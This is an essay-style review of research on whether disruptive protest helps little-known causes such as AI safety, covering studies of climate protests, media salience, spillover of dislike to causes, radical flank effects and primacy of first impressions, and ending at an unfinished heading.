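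Opponents may be the first to describe the cause to the public. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* describes a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars behind it, driven by a "doomsday prediction". Transformer argues that AI safety's habit of working behind closed doors left a vacuum for lobbyists and populists, and notes that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours AI, has reported raising more than $75 million. If people are going to hear a hostile description anyway, a protest should be compared with that description, and it may compare favourably. But the protest also risks giving opponents something to quote.

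This is a strong objection to silence, but Ruthenis wants comedians, newspapers and popular podcasts to reach the public first and protests to come later. The reason is that protests grow in stages. People who are willing to stand alone start one, their presence encourages others who need a little company, and each larger crowd brings out more cautious people. This can't happen until plenty of people privately share the concern. One reply was that a group should organize before then so that it is ready when an accident draws everyone's attention to the issue, as Germany's environmental movement was when the Fukushima nuclear disaster struck. That is a good reason to build an organization early, though the group could do much of the organizing without disrupting anyone.

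Moderates can also disown the radicals. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after just over two weeks, when clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later expressed regret for the wording. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home "unequivocally", but news reports named the group anyway because the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public chat server. Disowning someone probably works well with officials who already know both organizations, but a newcomer may learn of the moderate group only from a story about the person it is disowning.

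### Evidence that would count against the stigma view

Heavy coverage of a blockade wouldn't refute this view, because its holders expect people to notice the protest. Another poll showing that support for climate policy survived a disruptive protest wouldn't refute it either, since they can reply that people already knew about climate change.

A better test would check whether a protest makes people less receptive to later arguments for the cause. Researchers could again randomly assign newcomers to read about a blockade or about no protest, then some weeks later give everyone the same article by a moderate expert and measure their support. If the expert persuaded both groups equally, the claim about lasting first impressions would be wrong, even if those who read about the blockade had strongly disliked the protesters at the time.

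Testing whether disruptive protest keeps experts and officials away from a cause requires different evidence, such as how often officials agreed to meet moderate groups and how many researchers applied to work in the field before and after a protest. If those numbers held steady or rose across several little-known causes, critics would have much less reason to fear this harm.

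## Does disruptive protest make an issue more salient?

Defenders and critics of disruptive protest both assume that people notice a blockade. But that attention helps a cause only if the issue behind the blockade comes to mind more readily afterward. Almost all the research on this concerns climate change. Pollsters regularly ask about the climate, which makes effects easier to measure, but nearly everyone has already heard of climate change, so the results may not apply to an obscure cause.

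### Interviews before and after a protest

Researchers can't randomly expose half the population to a protest, so they find a survey that was already running when one took place and compare people interviewed shortly before it with people interviewed shortly after. If chance determined who was interviewed before and who after, the two groups should differ only in whether they could have heard about the protest. This is called a natural experiment. In an event study, researchers track the answers over the days or weeks around an event and look for a jump when it happens.

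*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) uses a large German household survey that interviews people all year on a schedule set well in advance. It compares answers from the two weeks before and the two weeks after each of 17 climate protests that made the evening television news between 2016 and 2020, including school strikes and blockades of coal mines. Across 24,535 interviews, the share of people with any concern about the consequences of climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, a change too small for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people to detect. The rise was 1.6 points after confrontational protests and 1.0 after school strikes, but that difference could easily be chance.

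The method can go wrong if different kinds of people answer before and after, so Brehm and Gruhl checked that the two groups were similar in age, education and politics. It can also go wrong if a heatwave or a United Nations climate summit in the same week as a protest causes the rise in worry. Brehm and Gruhl adjusted for both, and then ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Climate concern didn't rise around made-up protest dates, and the real protests didn't raise worry about immigration or job security. Worry about crime rose by 1.1 points, however, which may be chance or may reflect news of protesters breaking the law.

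These tests still can't rule out the influence of other climate news. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, found signs of this problem when comparing German cities where the Last Generation protested in 2022 with cities that had no protest in the same weeks. Environmental concern rose a day or two *before* the protests, although the group usually didn't announce them. Streyczek suspects that news stories were motivating the activists and raising public concern at the same time.

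Streyczek found no significant effect of the protests themselves, but the analysis covered only 29 protests and 1,068 people in the affected cities. The estimated effect on climate worry was a rise of 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, which is consistent with both Brehm and Gruhl's result and no effect. Comparing cities also misses any effect of national television, which people see whether or not a road near them was blocked.

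Both surveys asked how worried people were about the climate, which isn't quite the same as salience. Because the question mentions the issue, someone who hasn't thought about it in months can still truthfully answer "somewhat".

### Extinction Rebellion in April 2019

Research on Extinction Rebellion, which blocked five road junctions in central London for about ten days in April 2019, clearly shows the difference between concern and salience. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) analysed a representative panel of 832 people surveyed before the protest, 540 of whom answered again during it and 442 afterward. Surveying the same people again makes it less likely that changes in the results come from differences between the groups surveyed, but other news could still have affected their answers.

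Before the protest, 9% of people had heard of Extinction Rebellion. The figure was 48% during the protest and 50% a few weeks later. Environmental concern rose only slightly, and it rose no more among people who had just learned of the group than among those who still hadn't, which weakens the case that the protest caused the rise. Kenward and Brick mention the school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary as other possible causes. In their experiment, 1,441 people saw either coverage of the blockades (a BBC clip, a *Daily Mail* article or an activist video) or, for comparison, a BBC clip about Shakespeare's house. None of the protest coverage raised concern on average.

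But YouGov was also asking people to choose the three most important issues facing the country. The share who chose the environment rose from roughly 17% just before the protest to roughly 27% after it. Kenward and Brick think the timing makes the protest the most likely cause. If they are right, the protest mostly reminded people of a worry they already had. Kenward took part in the protest, and Extinction Rebellion collected the data through polling companies, but the researchers published most of their analysis plan before testing their hypotheses.

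*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (Kountouris and Williams, 2022) compares people interviewed before the same protest with people interviewed after it. Those interviewed afterward were less likely to oppose environmental policies, but no more likely to think that environmental crises were severe or close at hand. They were also less willing to pay extra for green products.

### Fourteen years of monthly polls

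A comparison over a few weeks can't show whether protest matters over years. *Modelling the fall and rise in the importance of the environment* (Kirby, 2023) uses monthly British polls from 2006 to 2019 that recorded the share of people who named the environment as one of the two most important issues. According to Cockburn's *Surge in public concern over environment and climate*, that share fell below 5% in 2012 and reached 25% shortly after the 2019 election.

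Over such a long period it is hard to tell whether protest raises attention or attention raises protest, since people join protests because they already care. Kirby therefore estimated several equations together, so that public attention, protest, news coverage and parliamentary debate could each affect the others. High attention predicted more protest, and a surge in protest predicted more attention in the following months.

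In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kirby adds that the size of recent protests seems to have mattered and their disruptiveness did not. If so, small groups would have little to gain from disruption alone. But Kirby measured disruptiveness by the number of arrests, which depends partly on the police. The effect also came largely from the last part of the period, when Extinction Rebellion and the school strikes were active at once, and one wave of protest is weak evidence for separating the effects of size and disruption.

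Kirby also found that news coverage followed public attention and protest from month to month but did not drive attention, which is surprising given the agenda-setting experiments. Monthly article counts may be too crude to detect effects that appeared within a week in the American experiment with 48 news outlets.

### Experiments with real news articles

Random assignment makes it possible to separate a protest's effect from that of other news. In Clara Vandeweerdt's study, which found a small policy backlash, some randomly chosen participants read a real article about a disruptive climate protest, either a motorway blockade in Denmark or the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. The others read nothing. Everyone then answered an open question about the most important political issues. The University of Copenhagen reports that readers were 10 to 19% more likely to name climate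 change. Their general concern about the climate didn't change, and readers of the Danish article became more favourable to the new motorways the activists opposed.

An experiment with one or two articles depends heavily on which articles the researcher picks. For a larger trial, Vandeweerdt and a collaborator collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest in the two years to October 2025, and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who had each just read one article with 649 who had read none. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives the preliminary results:

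| | Without an article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem | 13% | +13% |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5% |

The changes are almost certainly in percentage points, because a relative increase of 13% on a base of 13% would be under two points, too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. So mentions of the environment roughly doubled, to about 26%. There was again no measurable effect on concern about climate change. What the activists had done and how the journalist had written about it made little detectable difference.

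These are large effects on salience, but participants answered just after reading about the environment, and the researchers don't know how long the effects last. The comparison group read nothing, so the trial can't show whether an article about disruption raises salience more than one about another subject, such as floods. The trial does show that coverage of disruption, much of it hostile, still makes readers think of the environment. Özden's argument for disruption depends on that result and on evidence that disruption produces more coverage.

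### Just Stop Oil and the North Sea licences

That evidence comes from *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026), which tracked British newspaper coverage of Just Stop Oil from its launch in early 2022 until it gave up disruptive protest in March 2025. The group's main demand was that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects.

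Newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil considerably more than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, though both are far larger. The best comparison is from April 2023, when Extinction Rebellion, which had by then turned away from disruption, held a march in London that was between 100 and 1,000 times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month for a few small disruptive actions, which strongly suggests that journalists prefer disruption to numbers.

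Most of the coverage was about the protests, however. The news database Factiva most often filed articles mentioning Just Stop Oil under civil unrest, followed by crime. It filed almost as many under tennis as under climate change, because activists had interrupted Wimbledon. Only about 14% of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences. Even the *Guardian*, one of the papers least hostile to the group, stated its demand less often over time. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil stated the demand clearly. In June 2023, only 2 of 34 did.

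Readers seem to have learned about as much as this would suggest. In July 2023 Berglund and colleagues asked a non-representative sample of 250 people about the group. Although 83% had heard of it, only 17 people (7%) could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted. To count as accurate, an answer had to say that the group opposed *new* fossil fuel production and wasn't asking everyone to stop using oil at once.

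Berglund and colleagues found that the protests had limited success in broadening awareness of climate change, which was already very high. In YouGov's polls, worry about climate change hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. The protests may have reached some new readers through the sports pages, though most of them had probably heard of climate change already. In July 2023, 427 sports articles mentioned it, compared with an average of 157.

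British newspapers printed 106 articles that mentioned oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August. The increase followed a jump in mentions of Just Stop Oil. In later months, coverage of licences tended to fall when the group was quiet and rise when it returned to the headlines. But in the months when the group got the most attention, coverage of licences didn't rise to match, and the stories focused on the activists instead.

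Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil contributed to making the licences salient, while accepting that the correlation doesn't prove it. An obvious rival explanation is that the two main parties were fighting over the licences that same spring and summer, which newspapers would have covered without any protesters. The Conservative government was defending new licences as a way to rely less on Russian energy. Just Stop Oil was part of that argument, since the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". But Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position if the group had never existed.

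The researchers also counted newspaper articles but did not ask the public whether oil licences came to mind more readily in August than in March. The study therefore shows greater salience in the press and in Parliament, but not necessarily among voters. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

More attention didn't bring more agreement, at least at first. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Support had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues blame the government's campaign for the dip, because it occurred mainly among Conservative voters and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. That seems reasonable, but it means that front-page coverage of a movement's issue also gives opponents a reason to start campaigning on it.

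### Does disruption work best on a little-known part of a known issue?

Climate worry stayed flat while coverage of licences grew twelvefold, so disruption may work best on an obscure part of a famous issue. One reason is that attention to licences had a lot of room to grow, unlike worry about the climate. Another is that a reader who already understands why burning oil is a problem needs only one new fact, that the government plans to license more drilling, and a single sentence in an article about a tennis match can supply it.

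Other campaigns fit the pattern. Berglund and colleagues agree with Social Change Lab that Insulate Britain won attention for home insulation, a dull part of climate policy. In 2021, Berglund and Hayes wrote in *Insulate Britain* that the group seemed willing to be disliked in exchange for attention. Something similar may have happened with race in the United States. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that people searching online during the protests of 2014 and 2015 looked up police shootings and their victims, but in 2020 they also looked up prison abolition and redlining, the refusal of banks and insurers to serve certain neighbourhoods.

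Still, these are cases in which attention rose. A fair test would also include the obscure demands that activists blocked roads for and that were then forgotten. The twelvefold rise looks dramatic partly because it started from 106 articles. The licences also had an advantage besides being little known, because ministers were about to make a decision that the opposition was willing to fight. If a pending decision is what matters, an obscure demand without one might get little attention, while a well-known demand with one might get a lot. We can't tell from the Just Stop Oil study whether obscurity or the pending decision made the difference.

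### Other causes, and how long attention lasts

The broadest evidence from outside climate politics is much less encouraging. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) covers 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including immigration, guns, women's rights and race. Tweets and Google searches about the issue rose sharply when each wave began and returned to normal within about two weeks.

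They also used Gallup polls in which people could name up to three of the country's most important problems. In the first month, mentions of the protesters' issue rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. For an issue that 10% of people normally name, that is roughly 4.5 percentage points. The effect disappeared after three or four months.

However, many of these protests were responses to events. Protests against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, for example, came right after the ban, which was bound to make people think about immigration anyway. Gethin and Pons therefore looked separately at protests that organizers had planned months ahead, such as the Women's Marches. The rise for these protests was only about a third as large and was gone after a month. It averaged close to zero over the whole period after the protests began. The planned protests were also smaller, which may account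 for part of the difference.

Most of the 14 waves consisted largely of lawful marches, so they are weak evidence about blockades. In a later version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons single out the protests after the police killing of George Floyd as the exception, and suggest that protests which break rules have more impact than orderly ones. But those protests differed from the others in other ways too. The data begin too late to cover Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 encampment in New York that people often credit with putting inequality on the American agenda. The encampment came a few years after a financial crisis, so anyone testing that claim would again have to separate the effect of the protest from the effect of the events behind it.

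Some gains last longer than others. Brehm and Gruhl still found higher climate concern four to six weeks after a protest. In the research TriplePundit described, interest in Black Lives Matter's ideas lasted at least a year. Name recognition also lasts at least a few weeks, since as many people had heard of Extinction Rebellion a month after the blockades as during them. An issue's rank among people's worries is less stable, as we would expect from Wlezien's model.

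A group that wants to stay in the news has to keep protesting, and the same tactic may not work for long. Disruption is most likely to win coverage when it is new, according to the Cabot Institute (2021). British newspapers mentioned Extinction Rebellion more than 4,000 times in April 2019, but coverage fell once the pandemic began and was still declining after 2021.

### Applying this to an unknown issue

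Brehm and Gruhl found that protests had a larger effect when fewer people were already concerned, by about 1.4 points for every ten-point drop in prior concern, which seems to favour obscure causes. But weekly concern in their data ranged only from about 65 to 95%, too narrow a range to support extending the trend to an issue that only 10% of people worry about, where it would predict an effect of around 12 points. Nearly all the Germans who weren't worried about the climate had also heard of the issue, so a protest could prompt them to worry without having to explain the problem.

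The finding about coverage is probably the one that applies best to little-known causes. Journalists wrote about Just Stop Oil because it interrupted Wimbledon and threw soup at a famous painting, and activists for any cause can do the same. Animal rights activists' disruption of the Grand National, a British horse race, is a closer test of this than any climate protest.

The experiments on salience apply less well to little-known causes, because their readers could draw on years of other climate news. Someone who had just read about an unfamiliar cause might name it as one of the country's problems or just complain about protesters.

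Name recognition also helps a group less when its issue is unknown. In the small 2023 survey, 83% of people had heard of Just Stop Oil but only 7% knew its demand. That hardly mattered for climate activists, because most of the other 93% had heard about climate change elsewhere. For an unknown cause, that 7% might be nearly everyone who learned what the protest was about. Even so, 7% of British adults would be several million people, a large increase for a cause that almost no one had heard of.

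## Does dislike of protesters spread to their cause?

Many people who remember a protest group's name also dislike the group. Spillover is the spread of that dislike to the group's cause or to moderate groups that share the cause. It can be partial. For example, a driver stuck behind a Just Stop Oil blockade might be furious with the activists and lose all interest in joining a climate march, but still want an end to new oil licences and keep donating to Friends of the Earth.

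Researchers separately measure opinion of the radical group, opinion of moderate groups, support for the cause, and willingness to act. Nearly every study finds that people think worse of the activists or their actions after a disruptive protest. Findings on the other three measures conflict.

### From the protesters to the cause

The best-known evidence that dislike of protesters spreads to their cause comes from Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma*. Its six experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. They covered movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and extreme tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. The extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six. In five, people's negative reactions also led them to support the movement's central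 cause less, largely regardless of their politics or earlier views.

Feinberg and colleagues explain this through identification, the feeling that the protesters are people like oneself. In the last three experiments, they traced a sequence in which participants judged the extreme protest immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the movement, identified with it less and then supported it less. On this account, someone who partly agrees that farmed chickens suffer may still withhold support from the cause because its supporters seem unlike them.

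Activists may not expect this. An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, also studied self-described political activists and found that they were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed such tactics would win over the public.

As Özden pointed out, only one of the six experiments had a comparison group that saw no protest. A much larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, compared a control condition with four climate protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Among 8,001 French people, the extreme protests reduced support for the protest group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These reductions were larger for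 more extreme protests.

Other climate studies find that people dislike the protesters without turning against the cause. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave 1,698 people in Germany a fictitious news report about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists demonstrated in a park in one version and blocked the street next to it in another. A third version described the same blockade but added a driver who tried to drag a protester away. On an 11-point scale, average approval of the action was 8.0 for the park protest, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the driver. Support for the activists' demands was about the same in all three groups.

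The comparison is careful because the protests differed in little except the blockade. But Joly and colleagues recruited participants through social media and an email list, and the sample leaned left. Participants had also seen a lot of coverage of real blockades by the Last Generation. Of those who read about the park protest, 23% wrongly remembered that the activists had blocked the street. If people's image of climate activists was already that fixed, one more report could hardly change it, and any dislike may have spread to the cause before the experiment began. People reading about an unknown cause would have no earlier image of its activists.

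Davis, a psychologist who also worked on the Just Stop Oil study, tested the same idea using hostile press coverage (Davis, 2022). When Davis and colleagues described protesters in more negative terms, participants thought less of the protesters but did not support their demands any less. Davis writes that people may "shoot the messenger", but at least sometimes they hear the message. They can only hear it if the coverage includes it, and most articles about Just Stop Oil left out the group's demand.

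People's reports of their own reactions are a poor measure of spillover. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, Patterson and Mann report on an October 2022 survey of 1,031 American adults. 46% said that disruptive protests decreased their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said the protests increased it. Among Republicans, 69% chose "decrease", but many of them may have had little support to lose. Respondents were also asked whether burning fossil fuels endangers public health. Half of them, chosen at random, answered this after the question about protests, and the rest answered it before. The order made no significant difference. This is a weak test of spillover, because a brief mention of protest is much milder than a news report, and people can accept the science while rejecting climate policy.

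### Does familiarity protect a cause?

Jarren Nylund and colleagues ran two experiments in which people read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint, outside a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop. The first had 178 Australian psychology students and the second 511 people in Britain. In both, participants considered the disruptive activists more immoral and supported them less, whichever target the activists chose. But in the British experiment, people who read about the disruptive protest were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than those who read about the rally.

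Nylund suggested to Anthropocene Magazine that people may separate climate activists from their cause because climate change is so widely recognized as urgent. If so, an obscure cause would lack that protection. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Most Americans had opinions about abortion and Trump well before Feinberg and colleagues tested them, yet dislike of the protesters still spread to their cause, as it did in France over climate policy.

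Study size may explain some of the disagreement, since a small loss of support that shows up among 8,001 people can easily go unnoticed among 511. The choice of question may matter too, because concern about climate change is a broad attitude that people have often had for years, while they may have thought much less about a specific proposal such as a carbon tax or a new motorway. In the University of Copenhagen's account of Vandeweerdt's research, the backlash affected the policy that the activists demanded but not general concern. But Joly and colleagues found no loss of support for specific demands, and support for environmental policies rose slightly in the larger British trial of 100 news articles.

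Findings on willingness to act are also mixed. The French participants became less willing to join the climate movement, while Nylund's participants became more inclined to act on climate change. The same person could respond in both ways, for example by eating less meat but avoiding anything that involves activists. That would hurt a new movement that is short of volunteers.

### Contrast and assimilation

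Psychologists call the process behind positive radical flank effects contrast, and the one behind negative effects assimilation. Someone who has just read about activists throwing animal blood over delivery lorries may find a group that sings outside factory farms reasonable by comparison, or may expect the singers to behave badly too.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested which process prevails in two experiments. Participants read about one invented group and rated it, then read about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. In the first experiment (1,116 people), some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and doused lorries in blood and entrails. The second experiment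 (1,656 people) concerned climate groups, and the radical activists damaged property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Average rating | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate second group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
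| Climate: support for the moderate second group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate second group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

In both experiments, the radical tactics produced a small contrast effect, raising support for the moderates by about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. The radical tactics had no measurable effect on broader attitudes, such as plans to eat less meat or support for climate policies.

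Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demands. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the group called for either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. The extreme demand made people like the first group less, but it didn't reliably increase support for the moderates. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes radical proposals will make milder ones look reasonable.

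After reading about radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. This fits the theory of contrast, although Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that people may also identify with a group because they already support it. There was also a hint of assimilation in the climate experiment. Radical tactics made participants think that other people approved of the moderate group, and participants who thought this tended to support it more. After the researchers adjusted for this perceived approval, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative.

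Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments without knowing of Simpson and colleagues' results. Their participants read a fictitious newspaper article about two groups, and the radical group was violent rather than merely disruptive. In the British experiment, with 485 people, the groups opposed a university's decision to serve less sustainable food, and the radicals harassed people and injured a security guard. Average support for the moderates was 4.12 on a 7-point scale when the other group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, much larger than the gain Simpson and colleagues found. But readers rated the moderates as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent, which looks like assimilation.

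In the American experiment, 455 people read about two groups opposed to fracking. The moderates' gain was only 0.16 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The main effect was on the radicals, who received less support beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). Dasch and colleagues note a difference that might explain the weaker result. The American article said the two groups had once been a single organization and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no such history. Readers may find it harder to give moderates credit for being different if they know the moderates recently belonged to the same group as the radicals.

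Nobody has yet settled whether contrast failed in the American experiment or the sample was just too small. In October 2025, Sebastian Kane of Stanford posted a plan to repeat the experiment, titled *Replication of The Radical Flank*. Kane calculated that a study would need 615 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, whereas Dasch and colleagues had about 150. The plan's only data come from a pilot with five usable responses, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the original result.

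None of the four experiments presented the moderate group alone; it always appeared with another group, either radical or peaceful. The results therefore show that moderates sometimes do better beside radicals than beside other moderates, but not that they do better than they would alone.

The French experiment found no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group. Joly and colleagues found that the Berlin blockade neither helped nor harmed Fridays for Future. Moderate groups can gain support by contrast with radical ones, but they don't reliably do so.

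### The survey around the M25 blockade

Social Change Lab's M25 survey looked for a flank effect from a real protest. YouGov questioned 1,741 people on 4 November 2022, just before Just Stop Oil's blockade of the M25, and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more.

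This is a correlation, because people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. Those who followed the news closely that fortnight may have heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to environmental groups for other reasons, such as the widely covered United Nations climate summit, COP27, which ran from 6 to 18 November. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should have affected support for climate policies too. That support did rise overall, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. This makes the summit a less likely explanation for the link with Friends of the Earth, though people who noticed the blockade may have differed from the rest in other ways.

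The link also seems too weak to account for most of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each additional point of awareness went with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures use the original scales, the blockade would explain

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

of a total rise of 0.06, or about a third, even if the whole link were causal. The increase of 2.6 percentage points in support for Friends of the Earth is therefore probably a good deal larger than the flank effect. Berglund and colleagues say that surveys around real events support the effect only "to a very small extent".

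### When people don't know that moderates exist

Most of these studies made sure that people could tell the moderates from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues described the moderates right after the radicals, and Dasch and colleagues described both in one article, so their participants knew about the moderates, unlike someone who has read only about a blockade. The M25 survey described neither group, but it asked about both in the same questionnaire, and Social Change Lab accepts that this may have sharpened the difference between them. At least 87% of respondents had already heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade.

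This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers can't ask what people think of a moderate group without telling them that it exists. The experiment by Testori and two co-authors gets around it by measuring donations instead. In the main study, 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros, read one report about climate activists and decided whether to give some of the money to a climate charity. When the report was neutral in tone, people tended to find radical tactics less acceptable and less effective than moderate ones, and those who thought so tended to give less. This is consistent with spillover, but it doesn't establish that the tactics themselves reduced donations.

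Some invented numbers show why the public's ability to tell groups apart could matter so much. Suppose that, after a blockade, support for a moderate group rises by 3 points among people who can distinguish it from the radicals and falls by 5 points among people who can't. If *p* is the share of people who can, the average change is

3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5

which is positive only if *p* is above 62.5%. If 80% of people can tell the groups apart, as might be true of a famous movement, the moderates gain 1.4 points. If only 10% can, they lose 4.2. Nobody has measured the real values for a little-known cause, and the loss from assimilation might turn out to be much smaller than 5 points.

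The moderates could introduce themselves after the blockade, but a delay may hurt them. Simpson and colleagues suspect that contrast is strongest when people learn about both groups in quick succession, as their participants did. After a longer gap, people may be more likely to carry their impression of the radicals over to the moderates. Opponents can encourage this by claiming that the two groups are the same, while moderates can publicly distance themselves from the radicals.

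Even so, *The activist's dilemma* suggests that a little-known movement might consider more extreme action at first and become more moderate later to keep and build support. That could work if people who dislike the early protests are willing to reconsider when they meet the moderates.

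## Do first impressions of an unfamiliar issue last?

People may judge a stranger differently depending on what they hear first. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read six adjectives to two groups of college students and asked them to describe the person they imagined. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and the other group of 24 heard the same list in reverse. Most students whose list began with "intelligent" imagined an able person with some faults, while most whose list began with "envious" imagined someone whose problems got in the way of their abilities.

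Asch thought the students formed a general impression from the first words and interpreted the later words to fit it. Being critical seemed like a strength in someone intelligent but a flaw in someone envious. Similarly, a reader who already thinks of animal activists as fanatics might see a moderate campaigner's persistence as more fanaticism.

The effect had limits even in Asch's experiments. Another 24 students heard the list in one order and then the other. Of these, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it hadn't, some of the 10 because they had waited for the whole list before forming one. Asch also tried a list that began with "intelligent" and "skillful" and ended with "evasive". Some students played down or ignored the last word, but for others it overturned their whole impression.

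One of Asch's experiments is a little like reading about a blockade and meeting the moderates later. Asch split the six adjectives into a flattering half and an unflattering half, presented them as descriptions of two different people, and then revealed that they described the same person. Having already formed a view made it harder for the students to revise it. Of the 52 students, 32 found it hard to form an overall impression, compared with 9 of the 24 who had heard all six adjectives together. Even so, 33 of the 52 said they ended up with a new impression that differed from both earlier ones.

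Later evidence suggests that order matters less than Asch's descriptions imply. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, which records attempts to repeat Asch's work, lists a 2018 study by Sullivan that found only a small primacy effect. The only outright failure on the list concerned a different claim, that the words "warm" and "cold" are especially important.

Hearing a list of adjectives also differs from learning about a political issue. Asch read the words about five seconds apart, whereas months may pass between a blockade and the next thing someone hears about the cause. People also expect a person to have a coherent character, so they try to reconcile "intelligent" with "envious". They don't have to reconcile rude activists with suffering chickens, because both can easily exist. Asch's result therefore applies more directly to readers' opinions of the activists than to their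 opinions of farming.

### Running and memory-based judgements

Whether early information has more influence than later information depends partly on when people form a judgement. Some people keep a running judgement and adjust it each time they learn something. They may soon forget what they read and remember only the judgement. Others don't form a judgement until someone asks for one, and then they base it on whatever they can remember. These memory-based judgements tend to favour recent information because people remember it better.

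Suppose someone reads a hostile report about a blockade in January, worth −3 on some scale of support, and a persuasive article by a moderate expert in June, worth +2. These numbers are invented. Someone with a running judgement who gives the old verdict three quarters of the weight ends up at

0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × (+2) = −1.75

Someone who relies on memory may have nearly forgotten the blockade by June. If it gets a fifth of the weight, the result is

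0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × (+2) = +1.0

After reading the same two articles, one person is opposed and the other is in favour. People who update their judgement with each article favour early information when they discount or reinterpret whatever conflicts with the view they have already formed, as many of Asch's students did. They could instead give each new article its full weight, and then the first would have no advantage.

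Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, used political messages to test both ways of judging. Their first experiment concerned the Patriot Act, an American counterterrorism law. Some participants read statements for the law, which stressed the threat of terrorism, and others read statements against it, which stressed civil liberties. In a later session, they could read statements from the other side. To encourage a running judgement, the researchers asked some people how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. They asked others to rate how dynamic the wording was, which gave them less reason to form an opinion as they read. In the second experiment, participants received messages over several weeks about a plan to manage urban growth, and the researchers measured how inclined each person was to form opinions in general.

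When people read opposing messages together, the messages roughly cancelled out. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who made up their minds as they read had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first.

For most people, then, a hostile report about a blockade should lose much of its force by the time a moderate group reaches them. This helps the case for disruption, but the moderates' message will also fade, as will any support the blockade won. Someone who hears from an industry lobbyist last may side with the lobbyist.

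The result also makes the delay that worried Simpson and colleagues less of a concern. A moderate group that arrives later may not benefit from contrast with the radicals, but it can still persuade people with its arguments.

However, the participants had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, people can skip an article about a cause they dislike. In a later experiment on health care policy, *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) let some participants choose information for themselves. Those participants kept the opinion they had formed from the first message and rejected later messages against it. The same happened when the researchers repeated the early message several times.

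That result supports critics of disruption, but it may not fully apply to an obscure cause. Americans could find plenty to read on either side of the health care debate. Someone who has read about a blockade at a meat plant may not want to look for more, and their opinion could then fade.

### Experiments on unfamiliar technologies

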